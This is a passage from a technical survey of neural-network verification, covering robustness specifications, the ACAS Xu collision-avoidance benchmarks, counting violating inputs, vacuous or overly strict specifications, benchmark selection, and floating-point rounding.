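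Many systems have no such step and act on the top label alone. The robot in an earlier section selects the steering command with the highest score, and a wrong command scored at 24% moves it just as far as one scored at 99%. For such a system, standard robustness is the relevant requirement, because a network could be proven to meet the relaxed form and still fail in ways that matter.

Even with a rejection step, the specification's confidence threshold has to match the system's. If the specification allows errors below 80% confidence but the system accepts answers from 60%, errors between 60% and 80% reach the user. The relaxed form also does not guarantee that the system will answer. An attacker could alter the horse picture so that the system rejects it, which is a serious failure if the system must respond in time. The strong form prevents this if τ₂ is at least the system's acceptance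 threshold, because the system then accepts the original label throughout the region.

Another objection is that confidence may be badly calibrated, meaning it does not match how often the network is right. Athavale and colleagues (2024) concede that a network with low confidence everywhere satisfies their property vacuously. They reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that calibration is a separate field of research.

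Confidence is easier to change than this reply implies. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten leaves every label the same, so standard robustness is unaffected. But it would lower the confidence for the mistaken 120 km/h sign from 99.99% to at most 72%, and a relaxed specification with an 80% threshold would then allow the error. Very low confidences also occur in benchmark networks, such as the MNIST networks with values near 23%.

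Before using the relaxed form, an engineer should therefore fix the scale of the scores, then check on test data how often the network reaches τ and how often it is right when it does. This check covers only ordinary inputs, and the altered road sign shows that a network can be almost certain but wrong on an input that no test set is likely to contain.

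## Finding where a network fails: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may have been too much for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes to replace it. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 of these prototype networks in 2017, and they are still a standard benchmark. Each network has only five input variables, which makes it small enough for tools to measure how many inputs fail as well as check whether any do.

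### Five inputs and five scores

Each network receives:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the intruder's bearing, relative to the direction of flight
- the intruder's heading, relative to the same direction
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed.

The system chooses a network based on two more quantities, the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). This makes 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers.

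A network scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas the classifiers in the previous section select the class with the highest.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The table groups them by output condition.

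| Property | Situation | Output condition | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder | score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 hold, 4 undecided |
| 2 | same as property 1 | clear of conflict does not have the worst score | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated |
| 3 | intruder straight ahead, approaching | clear of conflict is not advised | 42 | all hold |
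| 4 | intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | clear of conflict is not advised | 42 | all hold |
| 7 | 100 seconds of vertical separation left | no strong turn | 1 | undecided |
| 8 | same, after "weak left", intruder behind | clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right | 1 | holds |
| 6 | distant intruder | clear of conflict | 1 | holds |
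| 9 | intruder nearby, after "weak right" | strong left | 1 | holds |
| 10 | distant intruder, after "strong left" | clear of conflict | 1 | holds |

From property 3 onwards, properties 3 and 4 allow four of the five advisories, property 7 allows three, property 8 allows two, and the rest allow one. These counts do not rank the properties by strength, because their input regions differ.

These descriptions are broader than the formulas. The proof of property 6, for example, covers distant intruders only if their heading is within 0.005 radians (about 0.3 degrees) of directly opposite, which is less than a thousandth of all headings.

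Properties 1 and 2 have the same input region, but neither implies the other. Property 1 requires the score for clear of conflict to be at most 1,500, while property 2 requires that it not be the worst (highest) of the five advisory scores. If clear of conflict scores 1,000 and every other advisory scores 900, only property 1 holds. If clear of conflict scores 2,000 and the others score 2,100, only property 2 holds. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, and property 1 held on all but 4 networks, which were undecided, so at least 31 networks satisfied property 1 but violated property 2.

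### From days to two minutes

In 2017, Reluplex needed about 110 hours for the 41 proofs of property 1 and another 50 hours for the single proof of property 6. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, which had a limit of 116 seconds per problem, nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each decided all 186 problems. The property held in 139 problems and was violated in 47. PyRAT missed one problem and CORA missed three.

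The competition has more problems than the 2017 study because it applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, including 15 combinations that Katz and colleagues left out. For example, they did not test properties 3 and 4 on the three networks for aircraft that were previously clear of conflict and have at least 60 seconds before losing vertical separation. They probably considered it reasonable to fly straight on there, so a "violated" verdict does not necessarily indicate a fault. If the 2017 verdicts were correct, 9 of the competition's 139 "holds" verdicts and 11 of its 47 "violated" verdicts come from the 15 added problems and the 5 that timed out in 2017.

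A tool called Relusplitter rewrites networks, including those from ACAS Xu, to make them harder to verify without changing the functions they compute. The 2026 competition kept the 186 problems, and Ladner and colleagues list two new ACAS Xu benchmarks with 50 problems each.

### Property 2 as a weak requirement

When an intruder is far away and much slower, one might expect the network to advise clear of conflict. Property 2 requires much less. If we rank the advisories from best to worst score and ignore ties, we can write four requirements, each weaker than the one before:

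1. Clear of conflict is first.
2. It is first or second.
3. It is among the first three.
4. It is among the first four.

The last of these requirements is property 2. In any counterexample to it, clear of conflict ranks fifth, so the same input also violates the other three requirements. The 35 networks that fail property 2 therefore also fail the requirement to advise clear of conflict. The one network that passes may still advise a turn, because it could rank clear of conflict second, third or fourth.

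Katz and colleagues report that the failures were later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a turning aircraft may be advised to keep turning even if the intruder is far away. This explains why "clear of conflict" is not ranked first, but not fully why it is ranked last, because a network can repeat "strong left" by ranking only that advisory above "clear of conflict".

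The preference for repeating the previous advisory also doesn't apply everywhere. Property 10 holds for a network whose previous advisory is "strong left", so this network always advises "clear of conflict" in one set of situations with a distant intruder. It very likely violates property 2, as all but one of the 36 tested networks do. To judge such failures, an engineer needs to know where they occur and how much of the region they cover.

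### Why allowing two advisories matters in property 8

Property 8 applies when the aircraft is already turning weakly left and the intruder is behind it on nearly the same heading. It allows the network to advise either continuing the turn or "clear of conflict".

The allowed sets for clear of conflict and weak left touch where the two scores tie, as in the earlier example of the robot that may steer left or right. A network can therefore advise clear of conflict for some inputs and weak left for others without advising anything else. Such a network satisfies property 8 but violates both "always clear of conflict" and "always weak left", so allowing both advisories does relax the requirement.

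The tested network still failed property 8. Reluplex found an input where one of the other three advisories has a lower score than both acceptable ones. This input also violates the two stricter versions. Katz and colleagues treated the failure as a fault to correct by retraining, because the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

### From one counterexample to the violating set

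The violating set consists of all the counterexamples in the input region. Branch and bound can approximate it if the tool continues after finding the first counterexample. For each box of inputs, the tool bounds the outputs. If all outputs within the bounds are allowed, the box is safe, and if all are forbidden, the whole box fails. Otherwise the tool splits the box and checks each part. Under property 2, for example, a box fails if "clear of conflict" has the worst score throughout it.

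The small network N from the earlier sections shows how this works. Under y ≤ 0.6, N fails for x above 0.8, which is 20% of the region [0, 1]. The tool repeatedly halves the piece that it cannot yet classify:

| Halvings | Undecided piece | Proved to fail | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0% | 0% to 50% |
| 2 | 0.75 to 1 | 0% | 0% to 25% |
| 3 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 12.5% | 12.5% to 25% |
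| 4 | 0.75 to 0.8125 | 18.75% | 18.75% to 25% |
| 5 | 0.78125 to 0.8125 | 18.75% | 18.75% to 21.875% |

Halving never reaches exactly 0.8, so one piece always remains undecided. With five inputs, many boxes lie across the border between safe and failing inputs. If the tool halves every side of these boxes, the undecided volume falls by about half, but the number of undecided boxes rises about 16-fold.

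Exact set computation avoids this problem for ReLU networks because it divides the input region into pieces on which the network is linear. If the output condition is also linear, the failing inputs in each piece form a shape with flat sides, which the tool can compute exactly. For N, the output on the piece from 0.5 to 1 is 2x − 1, which exceeds 0.6 exactly when x is above 0.8, so the piece needs no further splitting. NNV can find every counterexample this way, but the number of pieces can again be very large.

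If an engineer only needs the size of the violating set, counting methods can estimate it. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, explain that the counting problem is #P-complete, and so as hard as counting every solution of a 3-SAT formula. An ordinary verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but an exact counter has to classify every branch. Their tool ProVe_SLR classifies them using linear bounds and checks many boxes in parallel on a GPU.

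A faster method, CountingProVe, follows only one branch. At each split, it uses sampling to divide the counterexamples as evenly as possible between the two halves and keeps one half. After s splits, it counts the counterexamples in the remaining box exactly and multiplies the result by 2ˢ. The splits are never perfectly even, so the method reports a lower bound on the share, with more than 99% confidence.

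Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute guaranteed bounds on the probability of failure. The lower bound is the total probability of the boxes proved to fail, and the upper bound adds the probability of the undecided boxes, as in the table for N. The tool can stop as soon as the bounds are tight enough to decide whether the failure probability is within a given limit. For example, five halvings are enough to prove that N fails on less than 22% of inputs, but no number of halvings would prove that it fails on at most 20%, because the true share is exactly 20%.

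Their tool also accepts input distributions in which some inputs are more likely than others. The tool took 21 seconds on average on an earlier ACAS Xu case study of the probability that the advice stays the same, compared with 33 minutes for the previous tool. Boetius and colleagues also report that it compares favourably with ProVe_SLR on counting problems.

### How much of the region violates property 2

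Marzari and colleagues measured the share of inputs for which three networks violate property 2. The lower bounds on this share come from CountingProVe, with ProVe_SLR as its exact counter.

| Previous advisory | Seconds of vertical separation left | Violating share | Time | Lower bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong left | 5 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 1.28% | 45 min |
| strong left | 100 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.10% | 59 min |
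| strong right | 80 | 2.2% | 4 h 35 min | 1.76% | 51 min |

All three networks violate property 2, but the largest share of violating inputs is about 15 times the smallest. Each network fails to advise clear of conflict on at least its share of violating inputs, and possibly on many more, because an input violates property 2 only when clear of conflict ranks last.

Random sampling could have estimated these shares in far less time. With a million random inputs, the estimate for the second network would usually be within 0.01 percentage points of 0.15%. Exact counting is more useful when failures are very rare. On another small network, Marzari and colleagues found no failures in a million random inputs, but ProVe_SLR measured a violating share of 0.00012%. At that rate, a million random inputs would include 1.2 failures on average, and about three in ten tests of that size would find none.

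### Requirements derived from the aircraft's motion

The ten properties describe sensible advice, but a network could satisfy all of them and still cause a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with existing proofs about aircraft motion. Teuber and colleagues later did this for a related family of networks, which give advice on climbing and descending rather than turning.

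The VerSAILLE method starts from a control strategy already proved safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control moving objects. It uses this strategy to derive a specification of which outputs are acceptable in each state. If the network satisfies the specification in every state that the proof covers, the safety guarantee also applies to the network, with no time limit.

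The resulting output conditions often contain polynomials, as in the car-following example from an earlier section. Let p be the gap to the car in front and v the rate at which the gap changes, which is negative when the cars are getting closer. The network chooses the relative acceleration a, which is positive when it slows the approach. The largest possible value of a is B, and the next decision comes after at most T seconds. Apart from a further condition that rules out a collision between decisions, the network may choose a if

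p + vT + ½aT² > (v + aT)² / (2B).

The left side is the gap at the next decision, and the right side is the distance the car would then need to brake. With B = 100 and T = 0.1, suppose the gap is 5 and v is −25. If a is 0, the gap shrinks to 2.5, but the car would need 3.125 to brake, so the network must instead output a value of a above about 21.6. If the gap were 50, a = 0 would be acceptable.

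Standard verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, which works in four steps:

1. It encloses each polynomial in the specification between linear pieces.
2. It divides the input region according to the resulting linear conditions, so that the verifier explores each part only once.
3. An ordinary verifier, here nnenum, lists all regions with possible counterexamples.
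4. An exact solver checks the original polynomials in each of these regions and discards false alarms. This is feasible because the network is linear there.

For one of the aircraft networks, multiplying out the formula could have produced 39 trillion cases. Mosaic reduced them to about 19,000 queries.

Teuber and colleagues applied this to eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than clear of conflict. The intruder flew level, and they counted an advisory as a failure if it could bring the two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Vertical speeds in the table are in feet per minute.

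| Previous advisory | Verdict | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | holds | – | 0.35 |
| do not descend | holds | – | 0.28 |
| descend at 1,500 or more | violated | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| climb at 1,500 or more | violated | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | violated | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | violated | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | violated | 5,259 | 3.66 |
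| strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | violated | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing as advised when the network issues an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Six seconds later, it is dangerously close to another aircraft.

The number of regions does not show how large the violating set is, because a network that is linear only on very small pieces can have many regions with little total volume. The two "holds" verdicts are also limited. Teuber and colleagues did not check cases where the network advises "clear of conflict", and they found counterexamples for these two networks too when the intruder was climbing or descending.

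Knowing where a network fails can help repair it. One of the team's car-following networks chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. The team retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the practice runs inside the counterexample regions. They then proved that the network was safe except at gaps below 0.08, which an emergency brake could handle.

### Which inputs occur in flight

The shares for property 2 weight all inputs in its region equally, although real encounters are not spread evenly. The region covers drones flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, slightly faster than sound at sea level, and intruders flying at 60 feet per second or less, about 41 miles per hour. Few drones will ever be in this situation. The region makes up about 0.02% of the full input range, so the largest measured share, 2.2%, corresponds to roughly 4 inputs in a million overall.

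However, a small share may include situations that are common in practice. If the 0.15% in the second network were a strip of headings, it would be about half a degree wide, and random inputs would rarely fall inside it. But if the strip covered directly opposite headings, two aircraft flying towards each other along the same route could stay inside it for the whole encounter. A strip of distances with the same share would be only about 7 feet wide, and the aircraft would cross it in less than a hundredth of a second.

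A brief failure can also have lasting effects, because each advisory determines which network the system uses next. If that network tends to repeat the previous advisory, it may prolong a wrong turn.

The choice of distribution can also hide failures from testing. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a simulated airship around obstacles in random wind. It completed a 30,000-step test without crashing, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Crashes required particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind almost never produced. A crash probability computed with the same wind model would also have been low, even though real weather might produce such gusts more often.

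## Specifications that are too strict or too weak

A verdict can be correct and still not answer the user's question. A specification that is too strict forbids outputs the user would accept, so a "violated" verdict may not matter. One that is too weak allows outputs the user would reject or covers too few inputs, so a "holds" verdict may provide little assurance. A verifier cannot detect either problem, and one specification can have both. For example, a robustness requirement may forbid a reasonable change of label near one photograph and also fail to cover photographs taken in the rain.

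### Counterexamples that people would accept

Local robustness forbids any change of label near the chosen image, even if the altered image looks like something else. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. In one example, α,β-CROWN altered a handwritten 0 until the network labelled it 6, and the altered digit resembles a 6.

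The definitions of false and true positives assume an expert who gives each image one or more acceptable labels. A counterexample is a false positive if the expert accepts the network's label for the altered image, and a true positive otherwise.

No expert could inspect thousands of images, so the team had an ensemble of other trained classifiers vote on the labels. A label was acceptable if at least 3 of 9 classifiers chose it for MNIST digits, or at least 4 of 13 for CIFAR-10 photographs. For each dataset, the team ran α,β-CROWN on three networks and 1,000 images.

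The paper reports false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these figures match only the results for the first network on each dataset, with pixel changes of up to 0.03. Across all networks and settings, 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives.

The team then checked the first network's counterexamples by hand. On MNIST, the ensemble had wrongly accepted 13 of the 48 labels it accepted, and people would accept 44 of the 647 it rejected. The corrected count is 79 false positives among 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its own counts.) For CIFAR-10, the corrected rate is 5.7%.

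The ensemble can also guide the search. The modified specification requires the network to give every altered image a label that the ensemble accepts for the original image. If the ensemble accepts 1 and 7, a counterexample is an altered image for which some other label scores at least as high as both. For one handwritten 7, the ordinary search found an image that the network labelled 1, and the guided search found one that it labelled 8. The table shows the results for the first MNIST network, with the counterexamples sorted by hand.

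| Specification | Holds | Violated, label acceptable | Violated, label wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label must not change | 294 | 79 | 616 | 4 |
| Any label the ensemble accepts | 307 | 22 | 660 | 4 |

Among the counterexamples, the share of false positives fell from 11.4% to 3.2%. The team concludes that standard local robustness can be "overtly conservative", but the table only partly supports this. Only 13 more images passed, and for most images whose first counterexample was acceptable, the guided search found a worse one. Even if the 22 remaining false positives had no worse alternative, the standard verdict would have been misleading for only about 35 of 695 images, or 5%. A user who sees an acceptable counterexample should therefore search again before dismissing the verdict.

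### Proofs that pass vacuously

A specification passes vacuously if it holds for a reason unrelated to the behaviour in question. In the usual example, from hardware, a circuit that never receives a request satisfies "Every request is eventually granted." According to an industrial report quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and these passes always point to a real problem.

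Hardware engineers look for vacuous passes by changing the specification. *LASA* (2025) explains that a part of the specification has no effect if replacing it with "true" gives the same verdict as replacing it with "false". *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses similar replacements for control systems. This method also works for neural networks, with some additional checks.

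A specification with an empty input region holds for every network. For example, the requirement "if x ≥ 0.7 and x ≤ 0.6, then y ≤ 0.2" holds for the small network N from the earlier sections because no x meets both conditions. If a specification still holds after its output condition is replaced with one that no output can meet, its input region is empty. This test could settle the doubts about properties 2 and 4 in the gliding-drone study. A region may also contain only inputs that never occur in use, and counting how many recorded inputs fall inside it can help detect this.

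A specification may cover only a tiny input region. The MetaRoom benchmark, described by Ladner and colleagues, concerns a robot that recognises indoor objects. Its camera moves by distances such as 0.01 millimetres or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. If each region covers 0.01 millimetres on either side of a position, covering one centimetre would take 500 regions. To check for this problem, one can convert the region into physical units and compare it with the variation expected in use.

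A specification is too weak if its allowed set contains every possible output. For example, a sigmoid's output p is always between 0 and 1, so requiring p ≤ 1 tests nothing. Ten of the 16 limits on command changes in the drone study were too wide in the same way. One way to check for this problem is to remove the input condition so that the specification covers all inputs. If the specification still holds, either the network behaves well everywhere or the specification requires almost nothing. Testing the specification on a few untrained networks of the same design helps distinguish these cases, because an untrained network should fail a strict specification.

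**A tolerance widened until the proof succeeds.** An engineer who finds that N violates y ≤ 0.5 and y ≤ 0.8 may go on to prove y ≤ 1. This proof gives a useful bound on N's largest output, but it does not show that N is fit for use unless y ≤ 1 is strict enough for the application. To avoid this mistake, the engineer can record the required limit and the reason for it before the first run, then report the critical threshold alongside that limit.

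A specification can pass all these checks and still be too weak on its own. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is robust around every image, so robustness results are informative only alongside the network's accuracy.

### Limits from engineers and limits from data

Limits are safest when they come from the application. For example, the landing network's limit of 0.75 was the probability at which the aircraft abandons its approach. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes a drug-delivery system whose specification uses clinical units. The user supplies each patient's constants when compiling the specification, so the same specification works for many patients.

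Experts can rarely write such conditions for networks with hundreds of inputs. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, generate specifications from labelled data instead:

1. They train a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data on one input variable so that the examples in each part have similar labels.
2. Each final part of the tree is a box of inputs and becomes an input condition.
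3. The output condition is the most common label in the box. For numerical outputs, it is the range within one standard deviation of the mean.
4. They discard numerical ranges that are too wide, here more than 20% of the full range, because almost any network would satisfy them.

The specifications are tested on separate data. Precision is the share of covered examples whose true label meets the output condition. Recall measures coverage, so it falls when examples lie outside every box. F1 combines the two into one score.

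| Task | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network throughput (4 inputs) | human experts | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| | equal-sized cells | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| | AutoSpec | 71.9% | 100.0% | 83.6% |
| Intrusion detection (78 inputs) | clustering | 89.0% | 99.0% | 93.7% |
| | AutoSpec | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Choosing a radio beam (4,096 inputs) | clustering | 38.1% | 10.7% | 16.7% |
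| | AutoSpec | 43.2% | 100.0% | 60.4% |

In the throughput task, a network predicts a base station's data rate from the last four values. The experts wrote rules for steady trends, such as that levels 0, 2, 4 and 6 should lead to 8. AutoSpec covers far more cases and so has a much higher F1. The simpler method of cutting the inputs into equal cells did even better, but it did not finish within six hours on the two larger tasks.

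Low precision is a serious problem for verification because a network can violate the specification by predicting a real value correctly. About 28% of the real throughput values that AutoSpec's specifications covered fell outside the allowed range, compared with about 10% for the experts' rules. The one-standard-deviation rule makes such errors likely, since about 32% of normally distributed values lie outside that range.

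Jin and colleagues also give each specification a statistical guarantee. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, its true accuracy is at most 0.55 percentage points below the measured one. However, this accuracy counts every example outside the box as correct, so a specification whose box covers 0.1% of the data is at least 99.9% accurate even if every label inside the box is wrong. The proof also assumes that the specification was fixed before anyone looked at the data, but the team used the same examples to create the specifications and measure their accuracy.

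The generated specifications can still reveal real faults. In a small throughput network, the team found a case where the past values rose steadily but the network predicted a sharp drop. The team had trained this network on the same dataset they used to generate the specifications, so an error in the data could have affected both, and verification would not have revealed it.

### Benchmarks filtered for difficulty

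Benchmark designers prefer hard problems. Kaulen and colleagues give the same selection rules for 2025 as Ladner and colleagues do for 2026.

| Benchmark | How the designers selected problems |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Removed images that a simple bound-based method could prove. About 18% of the problems have known counterexamples. |
| ViT | Removed images that a simple method could prove, and those where a gradient search with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. |
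| ml4acopf | Adjusted the input change and the tolerance according to whether a simple gradient search easily found a counterexample. |
| TLLVerifyBench | Chose random thresholds, roughly half of them meant to fall inside the network's output range, and a random direction for each inequality. |

Removing easy cases from a benchmark can change the pass rate a lot. Suppose a simple method proves robustness for 600 of 1,000 images, a quick search finds counterexamples for 300, and the network is robust on 60 of the remaining 100. The pass rate over all the images is 66%. If the designers remove only the easy proofs, it drops to 15% (60 of 400). If they also remove the easy refutations, it is 60% (60 of 100).

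α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 problems in the ml4acopf benchmark in 2026. Because the benchmark's designers had adjusted the tolerances to resist a simple attack, these proofs do not show that the predictions are accurate enough for a power grid.

Under TLLVerifyBench's selection rule, about three in four problems should be violated. A threshold inside the output range is violated whether it is an upper or a lower bound, and one outside the range is violated in only one of those cases. In 2026, only 12 of 32 problems were violated, so the thresholds probably fell outside the range more often than intended. The networks are randomly generated, so neither proportion describes trained networks.

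Results for a whole test set are more informative, and Ladner and colleagues report them for six image classifiers, each tested on 10,000 images. With pixel changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN proved that one network was correct and robust on 66.04% of images, and a wider version on 60.28%. But it timed out on 6.58% of images for the first network and 14.33% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust.

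### Why so much work concerns local robustness

Alberti and colleagues argue that the field concentrates on local robustness partly because its tools and formats suit that property. The designers of VNN-LIB 1.0 had robustness in mind, so researchers had little reason to build verifiers for other requirements, such as those involving several networks, and users had few tools for checking them.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that local robustness cannot express relationships between several runs of a network. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers usually want to know about all relevant inputs, not the region around one of them.

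The 2026 competition partly supports this criticism. About half of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, containing roughly two-thirds of the problems, test whether a network keeps its answer when the input changes slightly. Four of the six benchmarks in the smaller extended track exist only in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format, which suggests that the old format had limited some designers.

Besides the format, another reason is that, as Alberti and colleagues acknowledge, people can specify robustness even for images and text, where a full description of correct behaviour is impractical. A script can produce a robustness specification from any image.

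*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) suggests using a second neural network to describe realistic changes. One competition benchmark already does this with a network that generates slanted versions of handwritten digits. How meaningful the proof is then depends on how realistic the generated images are.

As a remedy, Alberti and colleagues propose the richer specification language of their CAISAR platform. In one example, the output of one network feeds into another. Marabou's Python version reported a violation, while nnenum and PyRAT timed out after one hour. Every tool timed out on a second example, which requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125. CAISAR can express such requirements, but verifiers still need to become better at proving them.

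### From the verified network to the deployed one

A proof applies to the mathematical function given to the verifier, but the deployed program often does more, such as rescaling the network's inputs and outputs. In the ACAS Xu networks, a raw output s corresponds to a score of about 373.95s + 7.52, so property 1's limit of 1,500 is about 3.99 on the network's own scale. If a user wrote 1,500 in a query about the raw output, the specification would allow scores up to about 561,000 and would probably hold vacuously.

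Alberti and colleagues avoid this mistake by including the rescaling in the specification, which CAISAR then builds into the network. The added rescaling made verification harder. PyRAT decided six of ten ACAS Xu problems without it but only two with it. For nnenum, the number fell from ten to seven because of crashes. Marabou's Python version wrongly reported violations of three properties.

Rounding creates another difference, because a computer's sum can depend on the order in which it adds the terms. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier's bounds can contain the exact result but exclude a result that the deployed program produces. If the program always adds in the same known order, interval bounds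 computed in that order are reliable.

A property with no margin is especially vulnerable to rounding error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit arithmetic, the input 15 gives 0.9375, but the larger input 15.00000286 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994. The output should have risen by about 10⁻⁸, which is less than the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers at that size.

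Verifying the program's code would account for rounding, but current tools are not ready for this. The same study ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, they gave correct verdicts for 11% and incorrect ones for 3%.

A more practical remedy is to add a safety margin to the specification. If the deployed output never differs from the exact output y by more than m, a proof that y ≤ c − m guarantees that the deployed output is at most c.

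The margin m is hard to choose. When a computer adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about (n − 1) × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values sum to 100, this bound is 0.006, although the actual error is usually much smaller. Later layers can increase the error. If a network has very large weights that nearly cancel, the necessary margin may be wider than the whole output range.

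Some properties hold only without a margin. N satisfies y ≤ 1 but violates y ≤ 0.9999, so the user would have to change the network or accept a limit slightly above 1. Monotonicity cannot include a margin either, because a continuous function cannot rise by a fixed amount between inputs that are arbitrarily close. The user can instead allow a tiny decrease, such as 10⁻⁶, which would be enough for the SoftSign example.

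A margin for rounding may also be too small if engineers compress the network before deployment. A proof that the two versions differ by at most 0.125 would show how large the margin has to be, but every tool in the CAISAR test timed out on this kind of requirement. An output margin also doesn't protect against inputs outside the verified region, such as readings from a faulty sensor.
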